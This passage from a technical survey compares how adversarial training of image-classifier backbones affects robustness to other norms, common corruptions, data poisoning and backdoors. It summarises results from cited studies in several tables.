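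The proposed method first trains the head adversarially on the frozen robust backbone (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole model adversarially. Its average accuracy under AutoAttack across five datasets was 57.0%, compared with 48.3% when fine-tuning started from a random head. Much of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where fine-tuning the whole model added almost nothing to linear probing. Stanford Dogs takes its images from ImageNet, which gave the robust backbone an unusual advantage.

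The Stanford Dogs results also show that PGD can overstate inherited robustness. At ε = 8/255, adversarial linear probing was 45.5% accurate under PGD but 30.9% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Adapters fell less, from 42.2% to 36.3%, and so did better than linear probing under AutoAttack. Hua and colleagues suggest that linear probing relies on the backbone's robustness, which came from training at only 4/255. The 47.1% in the table above was measured only with PGD and may be too high for the same reason.

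### A comparison of 1,440 fine-tuned models

The broadest evidence on fine-tuned models comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). It covers 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million weights, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids; five of the 40 were robust. The researchers fine-tuned each backbone on six small datasets (everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and aerial photographs) in three ways: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

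They used two losses. One was the adversarial training described above. The other, TRADES, is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where x′ is the attacked image and KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for x′ differ from those for x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer after the attack. The researchers set β to 1. All training attacks used ε = 4/255.

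Each model was then tested on five kinds of image: clean images, common corruptions of medium severity, and attacks limited by three measures of size. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, the same as in training. The ℓ2 budget was 2, and the ℓ1 budget limited the sum of the absolute changes to 75. Only the corruptions and the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks were new to the models, although the paper calls all five kinds unseen.

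The researchers computed rank correlations after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning to see whether the tests agreed on which models were best. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of tests was 0.795, with averages for individual datasets ranging from 0.68 on pets to 0.85 on cars. Agreement was higher among large models (0.85) than among medium (0.68) or small ones (0.61). Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least with accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

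A developer choosing among large backbones can therefore expect the one that does best under ℓ∞ attacks to do fairly well on the other tests. The comparison includes no models fine-tuned without adversarial training, so it can't show that adversarial training caused the gains on those other tests. Part of the agreement between tests also comes from models that barely learned the task, since they rank low on every test. Averaged over all datasets and tests, the best of the 80 combinations of backbone and loss reached 66% accuracy, and the weakest reached 9%.

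The attack scores are probably too high as well. The paper's appendix suggests that each test image was tested against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, assigned in rotation.

Robust backbones were most useful when fine-tuning was limited. They took the top three places after five epochs and after linear probing, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Many of the backbones above it were pretrained on more data. For a fairer comparison, the next table includes only backbones of the same design, all pretrained on the standard ImageNet. It gives their average accuracy over all datasets and tests after 50 epochs with TRADES, calculated from the study's published totals.

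| Design | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-Base | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| DeiT-Small | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |

The robust backbone helped one design greatly but hurt another by almost 11 points, so Hua and colleagues' finding that it always helps may not extend beyond the two transformers they tested. Long fine-tuning still gave higher absolute accuracy. The best five-epoch model averaged only 26% and the best linear probe 30%.

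### From one norm to another

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 can slightly change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, the attacker can instead change a dozen values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so a model can be robust under one and fail under the other.

Croce and Hein tested this on a large CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks. It was 65.6% accurate under those, 66.9% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 and only 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs, attacking each batch of images in either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ norm. The method chooses ℓ1 with probability

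e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are the model's recent error rates under the two attacks. With error rates of 92% and 34%, it would spend 73% of the batches on ℓ1.

After three epochs, accuracy was 58.3% under ℓ1 attacks, 78.2% under ℓ2 attacks and 54.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks had fallen by 11 points, but the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks had risen from 8.1% to 51.2%.

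The ℓ2 score rose although the fine-tuning used no ℓ2 attacks. For a linear classifier with weights w, geometry explains this. An ℓ∞ attack can lower the correct class's lead by at most ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. An ℓ1 attack can lower it by at most ε₁ times the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞. Because ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, a classifier that withstands both attacks also withstands any ℓ2 attack up to size

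√(ε∞ · ε₁) = √(8/255 · 12) ≈ 0.61

This is more than the 0.5 in the test. Croce and Hein's measurements suggest that the rule also roughly holds for deep networks, which aren't linear.

On ImageNet, one epoch of the same fine-tuning raised a robust ResNet-50's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 0% to 24.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%. All these models were fine-tuned on their original training dataset, so no backbone was adapted to a new task and a new norm at once.

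### Common corruptions

Training against small perturbations can help with ordinary image damage if ε is small enough. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. An ordinary network was 74.5% accurate on the corrupted images. Adversarial training at ε = 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. A larger ε reduces clean accuracy more, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The training at 1/255 used a single-step attack, so a developer who wants only this benefit doesn't need PGD.

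The benefit almost disappeared on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting ε. That may explain some of the harm, though performance on fog and contrast changes also got worse in their own tests.

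Fog is also the exception when an attacker optimises the corruption. A CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch against ℓ∞ attacks was 32 percentage points more accurate than Croce and Hein's undefended network under optimised snow and 59 points more accurate under elastic distortion, but 11 points less accurate under optimised fog.

### Poisoned training data

A robust backbone should resist feature collision, because its features move little when the pixels change little.

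In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested this with bullseye polytope poisons, which surround the target image's features. They retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 1% of the images poisoned by perturbations of up to 16/255. The next table shows how each defence did in 20 trials.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
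|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 16/255 | 5% | 59.0% |
| Training against poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| Spectral signatures (a data filter) | 0% | 92.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. The filter did better without lowering clean accuracy, although Geiping and colleagues chose a setting that suits filters, with many poisons gathered around one target.

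The paper's own method, "training against poisons", changes the inner problem of the min-max formula. In each batch, it treats some images as possible targets and gives them a wrong label. It alters the other images so that training on them would teach the model that wrong label, then trains on all the images with their correct labels. Most of the protection is in the backbone. When the developer trained the head normally on a backbone made this way, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

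The method also worked when the developer updated every layer, cutting the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack from 80% to zero. Geiping and colleagues don't report the same test for ordinary PGD training, so how well PGD training protects against poisoning under full fine-tuning is unknown. Their backbone had also trained on CIFAR-10 before being fine-tuned on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which is easier than moving to a new task.

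### Backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, report that making a network more robust to adversarial examples makes it more vulnerable to backdoors. The paper's meta-reviewer at NeurIPS (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. The meta-reviewer's interpretation was that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones, and so learn a trigger more readily when it appears only on correctly labelled images of one class. Such a trigger is a very reliable sign of the class. Adversarial training discourages the model from using fragile details, but a bold patch changes pixels by far more than ε, so the model can still use it to identify the class.

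Later experiments suggest that the result depends on the trigger and on ε. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. When the trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch on correctly labelled images, the attack's success rate rose with ε and reached 100% at 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would predict. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. When the trigger was instead a faint picture blended over the whole image, adversarial training at ε = 4/255 cut the success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

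Gao and colleagues stopped the patch with less loss of clean accuracy by changing the inner attack. Their inner attack distorts the patch by moving pixels instead of changing their values. It cut backdoor success to 3.0% with 84.2% clean accuracy, but worked poorly against the blended picture. Combining both kinds of inner attack reduced average success over seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100.

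*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an even clearer benefit. A backdoor that always worked after ordinary training succeeded at most 5% of the time after PGD training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the PGD-trained model got 7% of its training images wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary model, apparently because it had failed to learn the poisoned examples. The higher training error would also give the developer a warning. However, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of the trade-off and reports that they generally found greater vulnerability to backdoors, so Gao and colleagues' results are best read as exceptions that depend on the trigger.

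These backdoors all enter through the training data. A BadEncoder backdoor is already in the backbone when fine-tuning begins, and none of these studies tests whether adversarial fine-tuning removes it.

### Results for each pair of threats

The last table shows how training against ℓ∞ attacks, usually with PGD, affects robustness to each of the other threats. It includes black-box attacks because Hua and colleagues' models kept much of their accuracy under the one in AutoAttack. Gen-AF, which fine-tunes an encoder adversarially, gives similar evidence for attacks computed on the public backbone.

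| Threat | Effect | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a new task | Helps if the backbone stays frozen or fine-tuning is adversarial | Fine-tuned (Shafahi and colleagues, Hua and colleagues) |
| Black-box attacks within the same ε | Helps | Fine-tuned (Hua and colleagues) |
| ℓ2 attacks | Helps | Already robust, same dataset (Croce and Hein) |
| ℓ1 attacks | Helps little without further training | Already robust, same dataset (Croce and Hein) |
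| Common corruptions | Mixed: helps on small images at small ε, can harm for fog and contrast | Mostly not fine-tuned (Kireev and colleagues); the fine-tuned comparison has no undefended models (*A Guide to Robust Generalization*) |
| Optimised weather and distortion | Mixed: helps for snow and distortion, harms for fog | From scratch (Croce and Hein) |
| Targeted poisoning, last layer retrained | Helps, at a high cost in clean accuracy | Last layer retrained, same dataset (Geiping and colleagues) |
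| Targeted poisoning, full fine-tuning | Untested with ordinary PGD training | – |
| Patch backdoor in training data | Mixed: often harms at moderate ε | From scratch (Gao and colleagues) |
| Whole-image backdoor in training data | Helps | From scratch (Gao and colleagues) |
| Backdoor in the pretrained backbone | Untested | – |
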